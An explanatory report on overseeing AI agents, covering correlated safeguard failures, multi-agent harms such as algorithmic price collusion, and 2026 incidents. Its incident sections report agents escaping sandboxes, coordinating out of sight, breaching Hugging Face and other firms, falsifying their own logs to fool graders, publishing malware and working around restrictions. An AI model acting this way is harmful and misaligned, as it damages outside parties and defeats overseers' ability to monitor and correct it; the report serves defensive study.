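Several rows have more than one "prevent", but the second tool may add little unless it relies on different evidence from the first. For example, if a fraudster emails a new account number, the payment software can compare it with the register, and an employee can phone the supplier on the number in the original contract, which stays the same even if the email fools the agent.

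Overlap is wasteful when both safeguards depend on the same evidence. Suppose an automated reviewer and the finance manager both read the agent's summary of the email, "new account, confirmed by phone". If that sentence is false, it could lead both of them to approve. A quick way to find such pairs is to ask what single false claim would get past both checks.

IMDA describes a related problem at Cyber Sierra, a compliance software company with an agent that fills in security questionnaires. A second model checked whether each answer matched the documents the agent had found. But some of those documents had expired, and an answer based on an expired policy would still pass the check. Cyber Sierra dealt with this by organising the documents by version and expiry date, so that the agent used only current ones. Adding a third model to read the same documents would have helped much less.

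Two safeguards can also share a weakness without sharing documents. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. A company that uses one model to check another therefore can't treat their agreement as two independent opinions. The check is still somewhat useful because the models sometimes disagree, and a person can then investigate.

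Letting the models discuss the question can make them less accurate. In another study that Reid and colleagues cite, adding one persuasive adversarial agent to a debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. They suggest collecting each model's first answer before it sees the others'. At the invoice company, an automated reviewer and the finance manager should therefore each examine the original email and the register before reading the agent's conclusion.

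### Small permitted actions that add up

Suppose the invoice company's contracts allow it 30 days to pay, and the agent may choose any date within that period. The company has told the agent to keep cash available. The agent starts paying 2,000 small suppliers on day 28 instead of day 8. Each supplier bills an average of $1,500 a month, so the company now holds about $2 million more of their money at any time. No payment is late, but some of the suppliers can't pay their staff.

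In the coverage table, this is an authorised action with a harmful result, but the tools are less likely to catch it than that row indicates because the harm builds up gradually. A reviewer has no reason to reject a payment made on day 28. A red team probably wouldn't look for the problem, because it involves no attacker. Evaluation on single invoices would find nothing wrong, but evaluation over a simulated month might reveal the problem if it graded the agent on its average delay for each group of suppliers.

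The action record contains all the evidence. A monthly query on payment times by supplier size can make provenance tracking detect the change, not just explain it, but someone has to think of the query first. The company could also set a limit across payments, such as an average delay of no more than 15 days for small suppliers. The payment software can enforce this limit even though it would allow each payment individually.

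Reid and colleagues call this pattern diffuse causation, where the harm comes from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. An investigator can't identify which payment caused the harm, however good the log is. They recommend deciding in advance who will answer for such outcomes. Here that could be whoever sets the payment policy.

### A chain of agents that each did their job

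In another example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company's chat agent for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chat agent accurately passes the request to a booking agent. The request doesn't mention a departure airport or a class of travel, so the booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. That assumption is usually correct, but this time the agent buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

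Even tests of the whole chain would find the fault only if they included contractors who live elsewhere. A red team might find it by sending incomplete requests. A travel manager who sees "flight to Sydney for conference" would approve the booking, but the contractor would spot the wrong airport immediately. The company should show the contractor the booking details before it pays.

The action record would contain both agents' messages but might omit the assumption that caused the mistake. Reid and colleagues suggest logging what each agent inferred as well as what it received. Like IMDA, they also recommend replacing free text between agents with a form with required fields. If the field for the departure airport is empty, the booking agent has to ask.

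Adding more agents to check the work may not be enough. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure and the later agents corrected only a small share of earlier errors. Agents can also work against each other while following their instructions. IMDA gives the example of a customer-support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue-protection agent that blocks those refunds. Neither agent can resolve this, because the company has given them conflicting goals.

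### Harm to someone outside the transaction

Suppose several sellers in an online marketplace tell their pricing agents to maximise profit. Each agent observes that rivals match its price cuts and often follow its price rises. The agents all settle on high prices without messaging each other or being told to cooperate. Reid and colleagues cite evidence from German petrol stations, where margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three sellers after stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms weren't language models, but researchers have since produced similar behaviour in simulations with language-model agents.

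The customers pay for this but run none of the four tools. A seller evaluating its agent would see higher profits and count the agent as a success. The seller's manager would have little reason to reject a profitable price, and its red team would look for ways the agent could harm the seller. Its records would show a series of sensible reactions to rivals' prices. The coverage table is therefore too optimistic for this case, because it applies only when whoever runs the tools wants to prevent the harm.

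The marketplace is better placed to act because it can look for matching price movements across sellers and suspend the agents involved. Reid and colleagues also propose that the marketplace's rules require sellers to monitor their agents and share the results, since a seller that gains from collusion is unlikely to do so voluntarily. Even then, similar prices may reflect similar costs, so the marketplace would need other evidence before accusing anyone.

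### Beyond one organisation

In a framework from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the rules that bind the agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations send agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and accept common rules. In open environments, agents encounter unfamiliar agents, and no central authority governs them all.

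The setting depends on where an organisation uses its agent rather than on how capable the agent is, and an organisation can misjudge the setting. The invoice company may regard its agent as internal, but if suppliers use agents to write their emails, its agent is already dealing with agents the company doesn't control. An outsider may also persuade an agent to follow a link or continue a conversation on another service, where the company's rules no longer apply.

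Suppose the invoice agent joins a marketplace and negotiates payment terms with suppliers' agents. The company's action record then covers only its own side of each deal. To follow a deal from start to finish, the company and the supplier need shared identities for their agents and logs that they can join. Each can sign its part of the record, but a signed account may still be false. Even with a shared format, they may misread each other's records if they understand "deadline" or "authorised" differently.

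In a marketplace, a human overseer can't always reverse an agent's decision. The finance manager can stop the company's own agent but can't cancel a deal once a supplier has acted on it. A cooling-off period would help, but the marketplace would have to provide it. The manager also can't see patterns across many companies' agents, so someone has to monitor the whole marketplace.

For evaluation, the company can build imitations of the suppliers' agents, but the results depend on its guesses about how the real ones behave. Joint tests in a shared environment would be more realistic. Red-teaming has the same difficulty. To learn whether an attack can spread between companies, participants would have to let testers compromise one agent and observe the others.

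In open environments, even agents' identities are unreliable. Security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could link its more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners. If one owner can run hundreds of agents, a supplier's agent with 300 good reviews may have written them all through other accounts. The invoice company would still have its own record of what its agent did, but it might never learn who ran the supplier's agent.

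The company can still oversee its own agent, but agents that deal with each other regularly may develop shorthand that people can't read. Nobody has the authority to shut down a stranger's agent, or to find every copy of an agent that has learned to duplicate itself. Test results also go out of date faster. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its tests when it has a handful of competitors, but six months later faces dozens with different strategies.

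Red-teaming can probably still catch the most failures here, because a company can attack its own agent without anyone's cooperation. Reid and colleagues recommend treating every stranger as a possible adversary, which is what a red team simulates. They say a company in this setting can either give its agent a narrow task and few permissions, or let it do more and rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation. The infrastructure for the second option is still largely immature, so the first is the wiser choice for the invoice company.

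### What the frameworks leave out

Reid and colleagues examine only failures that involve at least two agents, and treat single-agent failures as background. They don't analyse personal agents that deal with each other when no organisation governs either side, or people who break rules they have agreed to. They also exclude the gradual effects of handing human judgement to agents across society. Each handover may look reasonable and remain well controlled, yet together they could leave people with less say over their own lives. This harm would accumulate on a much larger scale than the late payments to small suppliers, and no single company's records would reveal it.

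IMDA calls its framework a living document and notes that researchers are still studying how far multi-agent systems bring new kinds of risk.

The largest stated exclusion is in ten principles for managing the risks of agents, set out by an international group of researchers, developers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026. The principles cover agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but not agents that work exactly as engineered and effectively pursue misaligned goals, which the group calls a broader systemic risk. The group also concedes that an organisation could satisfy all ten principles and still leave risks to people who have nothing to do with the agent's operation.

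These exclusions match the weakest parts of the coverage table. A company that follows such guidance closely can still have little protection against an agent with its own aims, and its customers' neighbours, competitors or suppliers may have less. The invoice company's safety case should list both risks as not covered by its evidence, so that the finance director either accepts them knowingly or reduces the agent's permissions.

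It is also hard to tell which rows deserve the most money. Reid and colleagues report that data on real agent failures is scarce, because public databases mostly record dramatic cases after the harm is known. Companies tend not to disclose the subtler failures they catch themselves. The invoice company can at least count its own failures and record which tool revealed each one and which tools missed it.

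## Whether several safeguards together catch more than one

Suppose the invoice company's automated reviewer misses 10% of bad payments and the finance manager misses 40%. Anywhere from 0% to 10% could get past both, depending on how often the manager catches the payments that the reviewer misses. Multiplying the two rates gives 4%, but this assumes that their misses are independent.

### The Swiss cheese argument

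Engineers call the use of several safeguards defence in depth. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Each safeguard catches some failures.
2. The safeguards miss different failures.
3. Adding a safeguard does not weaken the others.
4. Nobody bypasses the safeguards in practice.

If all four premises are true, each added safeguard lowers the share of failures that get through, and several mediocre safeguards can do better than one good one. Testing each safeguard alone can establish only the first premise.

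People often picture the argument as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a safeguard, its holes are the cases it misses, and an accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. The picture comes from James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces it to 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air-safety investigation bureau, suggested the comparison to Swiss cheese in the early 1990s. Reason then used it to explain accidents to doctors in *Human error* (2000), an article in the British Medical Journal.

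The safety engineer Nancy Leveson objected that James Reason's Swiss cheese model assumes independent barriers. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the model gives people from different professions a shared way to discuss accidents, and they quote Reason as saying he never meant it as a scientific model that an experiment could refute. That is a good defence of the model as a teaching aid, but it doesn't justify multiplying the safeguards' miss rates to estimate how often they would all miss the same problem.

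Reason's own work gives grounds to doubt that safeguards fail independently. In *Human error*, he observes that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people. A 1993 version of the diagram also had a separate path for management decisions that directly weaken the defences. At the invoice company, one budget cut could leave the approval queue understaffed, the tests out of date and the red team without work.

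The Swiss cheese model also fits accidents better than attacks. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005), the holes open and close at random and line up by chance. But a fraudster who can email the company repeatedly can search for a message that gets past every check instead of relying on chance.

### When miss rates multiply

Let m₁ be the first safeguard's miss rate. The share of failures that both safeguards miss is always

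P(both miss) = m₁ × m₂|₁,

where m₂|₁ is the second safeguard's miss rate on the cases that the first let through. If the misses are independent, m₂|₁ equals the second safeguard's ordinary miss rate, m₂, and the formula becomes m₁ × m₂. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* extends the multiplication to any number of layers, and notes that the result needs correcting where independence fails.

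Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail in one case in 10 billion. If the safeguards always fail together, the rate is still 10%, and a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time would fail a tenth as often as all ten together.

Even a rare shared cause limits what extra layers can achieve. Suppose that in 1% of fraud attempts the fraudster has also altered the supplier register, and every check relies on the register, so every check fails. In the other 99%, each check independently misses 10%. Three checks then miss

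0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1³ = 1.1%.

Six checks miss 1.0001%, so doubling their number has almost no effect. *SAGE* (2026), which describes layered guardrails for generative AI, proves more generally that extra layers cannot guarantee a joint miss rate below the probability of the shared cause. The invoice company would do better to add one check that doesn't use the register, such as a phone call to the number in the original contract.

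### What the 1,053 testers and the automated reviewer both missed

In the experiment that Anthropic used to support its new default, people and an automated reviewer judged the same dangerous commands, so their misses can be compared. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people blocked six that the reviewer allowed. Subtraction from the published totals gives the other two groups:

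| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the misses were independent, people and the automated reviewer would both have missed about 100 commands (116 × 910 ÷ 1,053). They both missed 110. The difference makes a person much less valuable as a second check, because people caught 13.6% of all the commands but only 5.2% of those that the automated reviewer missed (6 of 116). With so few catches, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%, but if the misses were independent, a shortfall this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

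The value of each reviewer depends on what the other already catches. Using both would give a miss rate of 10.4%, compared with 11.0% for the automated reviewer alone and 86.4% for the people alone. The automated reviewer blocked 88% of the commands that people approved and 89% of all commands, so the overlap barely affects its contribution.

These figures compare people and software reviewing the same commands separately. They don't measure how well the two would work together if the software screened commands first. People would then see fewer requests and might be more alert, or they might trust the software and look less closely.

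### Pairs of automated judges

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) ran a similar comparison of five automated safeguards on 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough to block. One safeguard was a fixed set of 174 text patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
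| Fixed rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The second language model missed only a tenth of all dangerous actions, but about half of those the first had missed. Yang also expresses each result as an equivalent number of independent layers. When referrals to a person count as misses, any two of the language models are equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules and one language model are equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1.

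Choosing a judge from another company made little difference. Each pairing of a DeepSeek model with one of the other judges, from OpenAI and Anthropic, was worth only about 1.3 layers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also suggests that changing the company isn't enough. It found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models. If that pattern continues, better models will be better reviewers, but each additional one will add less. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which separates a judge's own errors from those it shares with others, also notes that adding judges helps less than their number suggests.

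Some cases are hard for any judge, which may explain the overlap more simply than similar training does. Yang estimated that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the excess overlap, depending on the method, and concluded that the share can't be determined from the data. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had the same problem when it compared language models with another kind of AI grader. The two kinds made many of the same mistakes, and the possible reasons included shared training, unstated grading conventions and cases on which human raters disagreed. The company needs to know which reason applies, because a differently trained model won't help if the email lacks the information that would expose the fraud.

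The good result for the fixed rules also has limits. Yang found no significant link between the rules' misses and the models' misses, but could not establish that they were independent. The rules weren't written for cloud computing, and they missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection centred on it. On a collection from another research team, the rules and the models missed many of the same actions. Nobody in the main test adapted attacks to defeat the safeguards.

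### Three things that safeguards share

Suppose the invoice company uses one model as its agent, its automated reviewer and the grader of its tests. A supplier writes that its bank has merged and that payments should go to a new account. If the model treats such messages as routine, the agent drafts the payment, the reviewer approves it and the grader marks the draft correct. The company would see no failed tests and no blocked payments. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the same problem in software development, where some defects are hard to see at every stage when similar models write, defend and attack a program.

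The paper connects this to an older experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether independently written programs for the same task would fail on different inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a task. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites a recent version with twelve language models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five models' programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

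Safeguards can also share a list of threats. The company might use one list to write its tests, brief its red team and instruct its reviewer. If the list covers changed bank details but not bills split into several invoices, a fraud like the one in April gets past all three, even if different people and models do the work.

The last way safeguards can fail together is by sharing a record. If the harness omits a tool call from the agent's log, everyone who relies on that log misses the call, and adding another reader won't help catch it.

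### Shared weaknesses in training methods

Developers rely on several methods to make a model safe during training, and these may also share weaknesses. Dung and Mai compared seven such methods against seven conditions in which a method might fail. In one, the model pretends to share its developers' aims. In another, its good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, had almost the same weaknesses as two other methods. One is a variant that replaces the people with an AI system, and the other uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three were vulnerable to five of the seven conditions, and the two that involve more than one AI system were also vulnerable to collusion between systems. Six of the seven methods, including these three, could fail if good behaviour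 does not carry over to new situations.

Dung and Mai see more promise in combining methods with different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, which may expose deception by one of them. In representation engineering, developers identify and change a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge that almost every condition that makes one method fail leaves the other working. But they knew of no demonstration of debate in a leading general-purpose model, so the combination remains a proposal.

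The comparison is useful for finding weaknesses to investigate, but it can't supply a correlation for the formula. Dung and Mai judged each entry by argument instead of measuring it, and they call the analysis exploratory. They are also inconsistent about one method, iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems. They list it as safe from deception and collusion in their table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

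They also left out monitoring and evaluation, so the comparison doesn't show that the four governance tools share these weaknesses. But one weakness could easily carry over. A model that behaves well only in situations like its training might also pass tests that resemble its training, in which case training and evaluation would fail together.

Another obstacle is that the methods that shared the fewest weaknesses with current practice tended to cost the most money or reduce performance the most. The invoice company has the same problem on a smaller scale, since having a second model read the same email costs very little, while phoning suppliers takes about 33 hours a month.

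### When one check weakens another

*Hot cheese*, which proposes a revised version of Reason's Swiss cheese model, acknowledges the criticism that the original is too static. Adding a slice to the model leaves the other slices unchanged, but a human reviewer may behave differently when another safeguard is added after them.

Suppose again that the automated reviewer misses 10% of bad payments and the finance manager, working alone, would miss 40%. The manager knows that software has already checked each payment, so checks less carefully and now misses 90%. Even if their misses are independent, the pair misses 9%, hardly better than the software alone. The engineers, knowing that a person also checks the payments, then loosen the software to reduce complaints about blocked payments, and its miss rate rises to 20%. The pair now misses 18%, almost twice as much as the software did before the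 company added the manager.

The manager's relaxing could not by itself have made the pair worse than the original safeguard, because a second check can only remove failures that the first lets through. The pair became worse because the company also weakened the original safeguard. Neither Anthropic nor Yang tested a person checking after an automated reviewer, so their results can't show how large the effect is in practice.

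A new safeguard can also take attention from an existing one. In Turan's simulation, escalating more actions eventually let more dangerous actions through. If the invoice company adds a program that sends 300 possible duplicate invoices a month to staff who already do 800 reviews, the time for each review falls from ten minutes to about seven. The program might catch two duplicates while the hurried staff miss three fraudulent accounts, and a test of the program alone would show only the two catches.

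The way testers count referrals to a person can hide this problem. One judge in Yang's experiment referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if every referral counted as a catch and 9.8% if every referral counted as a miss. Switching between the two counts reversed five of the study's conclusions. The right figure depends on how many of the referred actions the person would stop. Someone who caught dangerous commands at the same rate as Anthropic's testers would stop only about six of the 47.

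### Safeguards that people go around

A safeguard can't catch an action that never reaches it. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. In addition, 62% of users had at some point either turned off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. The automated reviewer now suspends the broadest of the users' rules while it is running, so that commands can't use them to skip review.

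Bypasses limit a whole group of safeguards, just as a shared cause of failure does. Suppose the invoice company's checks together miss 1% of the bad payments they examine, but 5% of all bad payments go through an emergency route that skips every check. The overall miss rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%, and improving the checks can't bring it below 5%. When the company compares its bank statement with its logs, it should count every payment that skipped a check, even if there was a good reason for skipping it.

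### Making safeguards differ

Using models from several developers is the easiest remedy, but the evidence for it is weak. It is still worth doing when it costs little.

Adding a different kind of check usually catches more than adding another of the same kind. Yang formed the four possible panels of three language-model judges and measured how many of the dangerous actions each panel missed were caught by a further safeguard. With referrals counted as misses, the fixed rules made 86 additional catches across the four panels, and a fourth language model made 22. These totals count some actions more than once because the panels overlap.

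Giving monitors different evidence may matter more than using different models. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested this on simulated invoice payments. Each monitor read one of three records: the invoice email, the supplier's entry in the accounting system or the supplier's web portal. Each attack that reliably led monitors to approve fraud worked through one record and fooled only the monitors that read it. Safeguards should therefore require approvals based on at least two records instead of counting votes. On new data, this rule was as safe as the best vote-counting rule but blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4%.

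Even when monitors read separate sources, notes planted in the agent's explanation, which every monitor also read, persuaded many of the smaller models to block correct payments. Under one such attack, only monitors of a single record still approved, so no rule for combining the language models' verdicts could have both stopped every fraud and allowed every correct payment. Adding an ordinary program, which the planted text could not influence, to compare the payment with the accounting record made such a rule possible for the attacks that Zanolini measured.

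Separate teams can reduce the risk of a shared list of threats, but the Knight and Leveson experiment suggests that separation alone is not enough. Two teams of language-model specialists may overlook the same accounting trick. The invoice company could ask its accounts staff and its security team to write their threat lists separately and compare them afterwards. Threats that appear on only one list would show what the second team had added.

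### Measuring what a safeguard adds

The benefit of adding a safeguard, its marginal value, is

P(all the others miss) × its catch rate on those cases.

In the study of testers, adding people to the automated reviewer raised the number caught by 6 out of 1,053, or about 0.6 percentage points. A safeguard's accuracy by itself can be a poor guide to how much it adds to others. When Yang added rules for cloud computing to the fixed rule set, its miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing more that the panels of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions when used alone, yet it added nine catches across the four panels.

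The invoice company could measure how much each check adds to the others by running every check on the same 600 bad test payments, without sharing results between checks. Suppose the automated reviewer misses 60. Of those, a second model catches 10 and phone calls catch 45, including eight of the second model's 10. The phone calls then add 37 catches to those of the two models, while the second model adds only two to those of the automated reviewer and the phone calls. These numbers are invented, but results like them would give the company a reason to protect the time for phone calls before paying for a third model.

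That test would not reveal a reviewer who becomes less careful when another check is added, so the company also needs to plant errors in the live queue and compare the catch rate before and after it adds a check. It should also run ordinary payments through the same combinations of checks. Even 600 bad payments give only a rough joint miss rate. If all the checks together miss three of them, the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 1.5%.

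Finally, the red team should attack the safeguards together as well as separately. Yang warns that even two nearly independent safeguards may not withstand an attacker who looks for cases that both miss. In an earlier study that Yang cites, an adaptive attacker tried to get past seven layers of defence around one language model, and the layers' misses were positively correlated in all 15 pairs that the researchers could measure. At the invoice company, the red team would forge an email, alter the supplier register and answer the callback in the same exercise.

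## What the agent incidents of 2026 showed about each tool

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI got past several safeguards at once without being asked to. The same month, Anthropic discovered that its agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Both companies published long accounts of what happened, which makes it possible to see how each of the four tools performed.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

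OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI ran the models without some of the safeguards its products have, to measure their full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal system, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. By 13 July the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the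 agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had a task they could not solve. OpenAI found in its technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags by cheating. But they had read that the grader would also check how they obtained a flag, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it.

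That search led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find information about the grader. Wijk and colleagues used a model to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model classified 97 of them as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' past attempts. For about 60, understanding the grader seemed to be the main motive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how an agent had obtained its flag.

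Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Many agents, including all 11 of the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

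OpenAI's staff noticed the agents on 19 July, when a security tool flagged unusual use of credentials inside the company. They began stopping the tests and connected them to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. By then, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for almost a week, and OpenAI had not knowingly done anything to end it. Agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

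### The falsified records

Some agents falsified parts of the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed, or about 7%. That share can't be extended to all of OpenAI's logs, because the investigators reviewed mainly agents that had used the message board. Nobody has published a figure for the tens of thousands of agents that had not.

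Every falsification the investigators found was a small test, such as a recorded result that did not match the command beside it. They found no agent that had used the method to hide a whole attack. The agents' reasoning suggests they were trying to deceive the automated grader and rarely mentions deceiving people. The true share is probably somewhat higher than 7%, because the search missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways. An earlier search for deception had missed all the falsified records.

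Wijk and colleagues describe altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. OpenAI's technical report seems to contradict this, stating that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two reports may be referring to different logs or runs, but neither explains the discrepancy. Wijk and colleagues give specific examples, so their report is the stronger evidence, at least for the transcripts they read. A hash chain would not have exposed these entries, because they were already false when they were recorded.

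### What Anthropic found in its transcripts

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents across six runs, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each incident, Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access. This was untrue because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests.

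| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took a company's credentials and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

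The malicious package was available for about an hour before the public registry's security system removed it. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. By 30 July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, neither of which had noticed anything.

The first search missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the incident came to light after Anthropic, while compiling material for METR in August, came across a batch of transcripts that the search had left out. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic then widened the search to about 481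 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic announced on 9 September that the wider search had found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Anthropic reported less serious cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

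### Evaluation: what the tests revealed

Both companies had set out to measure what their models could do, but they learned more about how the models behaved. Even before the attack, ExploitGym was a flawed measure of ability, because an agent would have passed by submitting a flag it had obtained by cheating. A high score could therefore have meant skill at hacking the target or skill at getting around the test.

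Unsolvable tasks made the problem worse. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to attack in the intended way. Agents given such tasks had a reason to try something else, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer it let them work. Some were allowed far more reasoning than OpenAI's products offer. Requiring a working reference solution for each task would have identified the broken ones in advance, but producing one for every hard security research problem would be expensive.

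After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. Running the model with ChatGPT's harness and instructions could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI calls its similar experiments with Codex preliminary. If the result holds up, it is a strong argument for testing the whole agent. It also suggests that a safety result from a finished product is weak evidence of how the same model behaves in a research environment.

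OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident. The result is therefore like a good score on a stored list of attacks, and the monitors might do much worse on an incident that unfolds differently.

### Red-teaming: what earlier attacks had covered

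OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the incident, but the agents combined weaknesses that nobody had known about. The events of early July show that a repair may achieve little against an attacker who keeps looking for other weaknesses. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. Its engineers blocked the route they knew of, and a rebuilt service came online early on 6 July. Less than 48 hours later, just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet by a different route.

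OpenAI's account of those two days describes patches and new restrictions, but no new red-teaming of the repaired service before the tests resumed. A red team with the same models and a few days might have found the second route first. That would have delayed the tests, which is presumably why companies are tempted to skip this step.

Anthropic had been using its models to probe its own sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview, but that work did not cover the partner's environment, where the connection was open. This was a simpler gap, which someone without an attacker's skills could have found before the first run by trying to open a public website from inside the sandbox. Before the invoice company tests its agent, it should likewise confirm that the test system can't send a real payment or email.

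### Human oversight: when a person could have stepped in

People at OpenAI had at least three chances to intervene before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, the company found the compromised service, but the leaders handling that response did not know how significant the messages between agents were. OpenAI let the tests resume two days later.

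People noticed the warning signs, but word of them did not reach anyone who both understood them and had the authority to stop the tests. This does not look like approval fatigue. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signs should have led to a response sooner.

The agents didn't alert a human either. Wijk and colleagues searched all of their transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered doing so. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no way to reach a person and did not look for one.

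The agents asked one another for permission. They developed conventions for claiming work, pausing it and vetoing proposals. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, received none and went ahead. Another stopped because it judged it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated this message as authorisation, although the sender had no authority to give it.

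The agents' own restraint occasionally worked. One agent vetoed another's plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the other agent dropped it. A few others read the message board and declined to take part. But of the agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, so a company could not have relied on agents to restrain themselves.

Nobody at Anthropic was watching in time to intervene. The company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Someone watching Mythos 5 would have had many chances to step in. To publish its package, the model needed an account, which required an email address. To get the email address, it tried to get a phone number and then the money to pay for one. Anthropic says a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer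 an exercise.

Anthropic also describes a failure of oversight earlier in development. Automated monitors had flagged some training tasks in which a model could earn rewards by cheating, but human reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false alarms, and the flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

### Provenance tracking: what the records could establish

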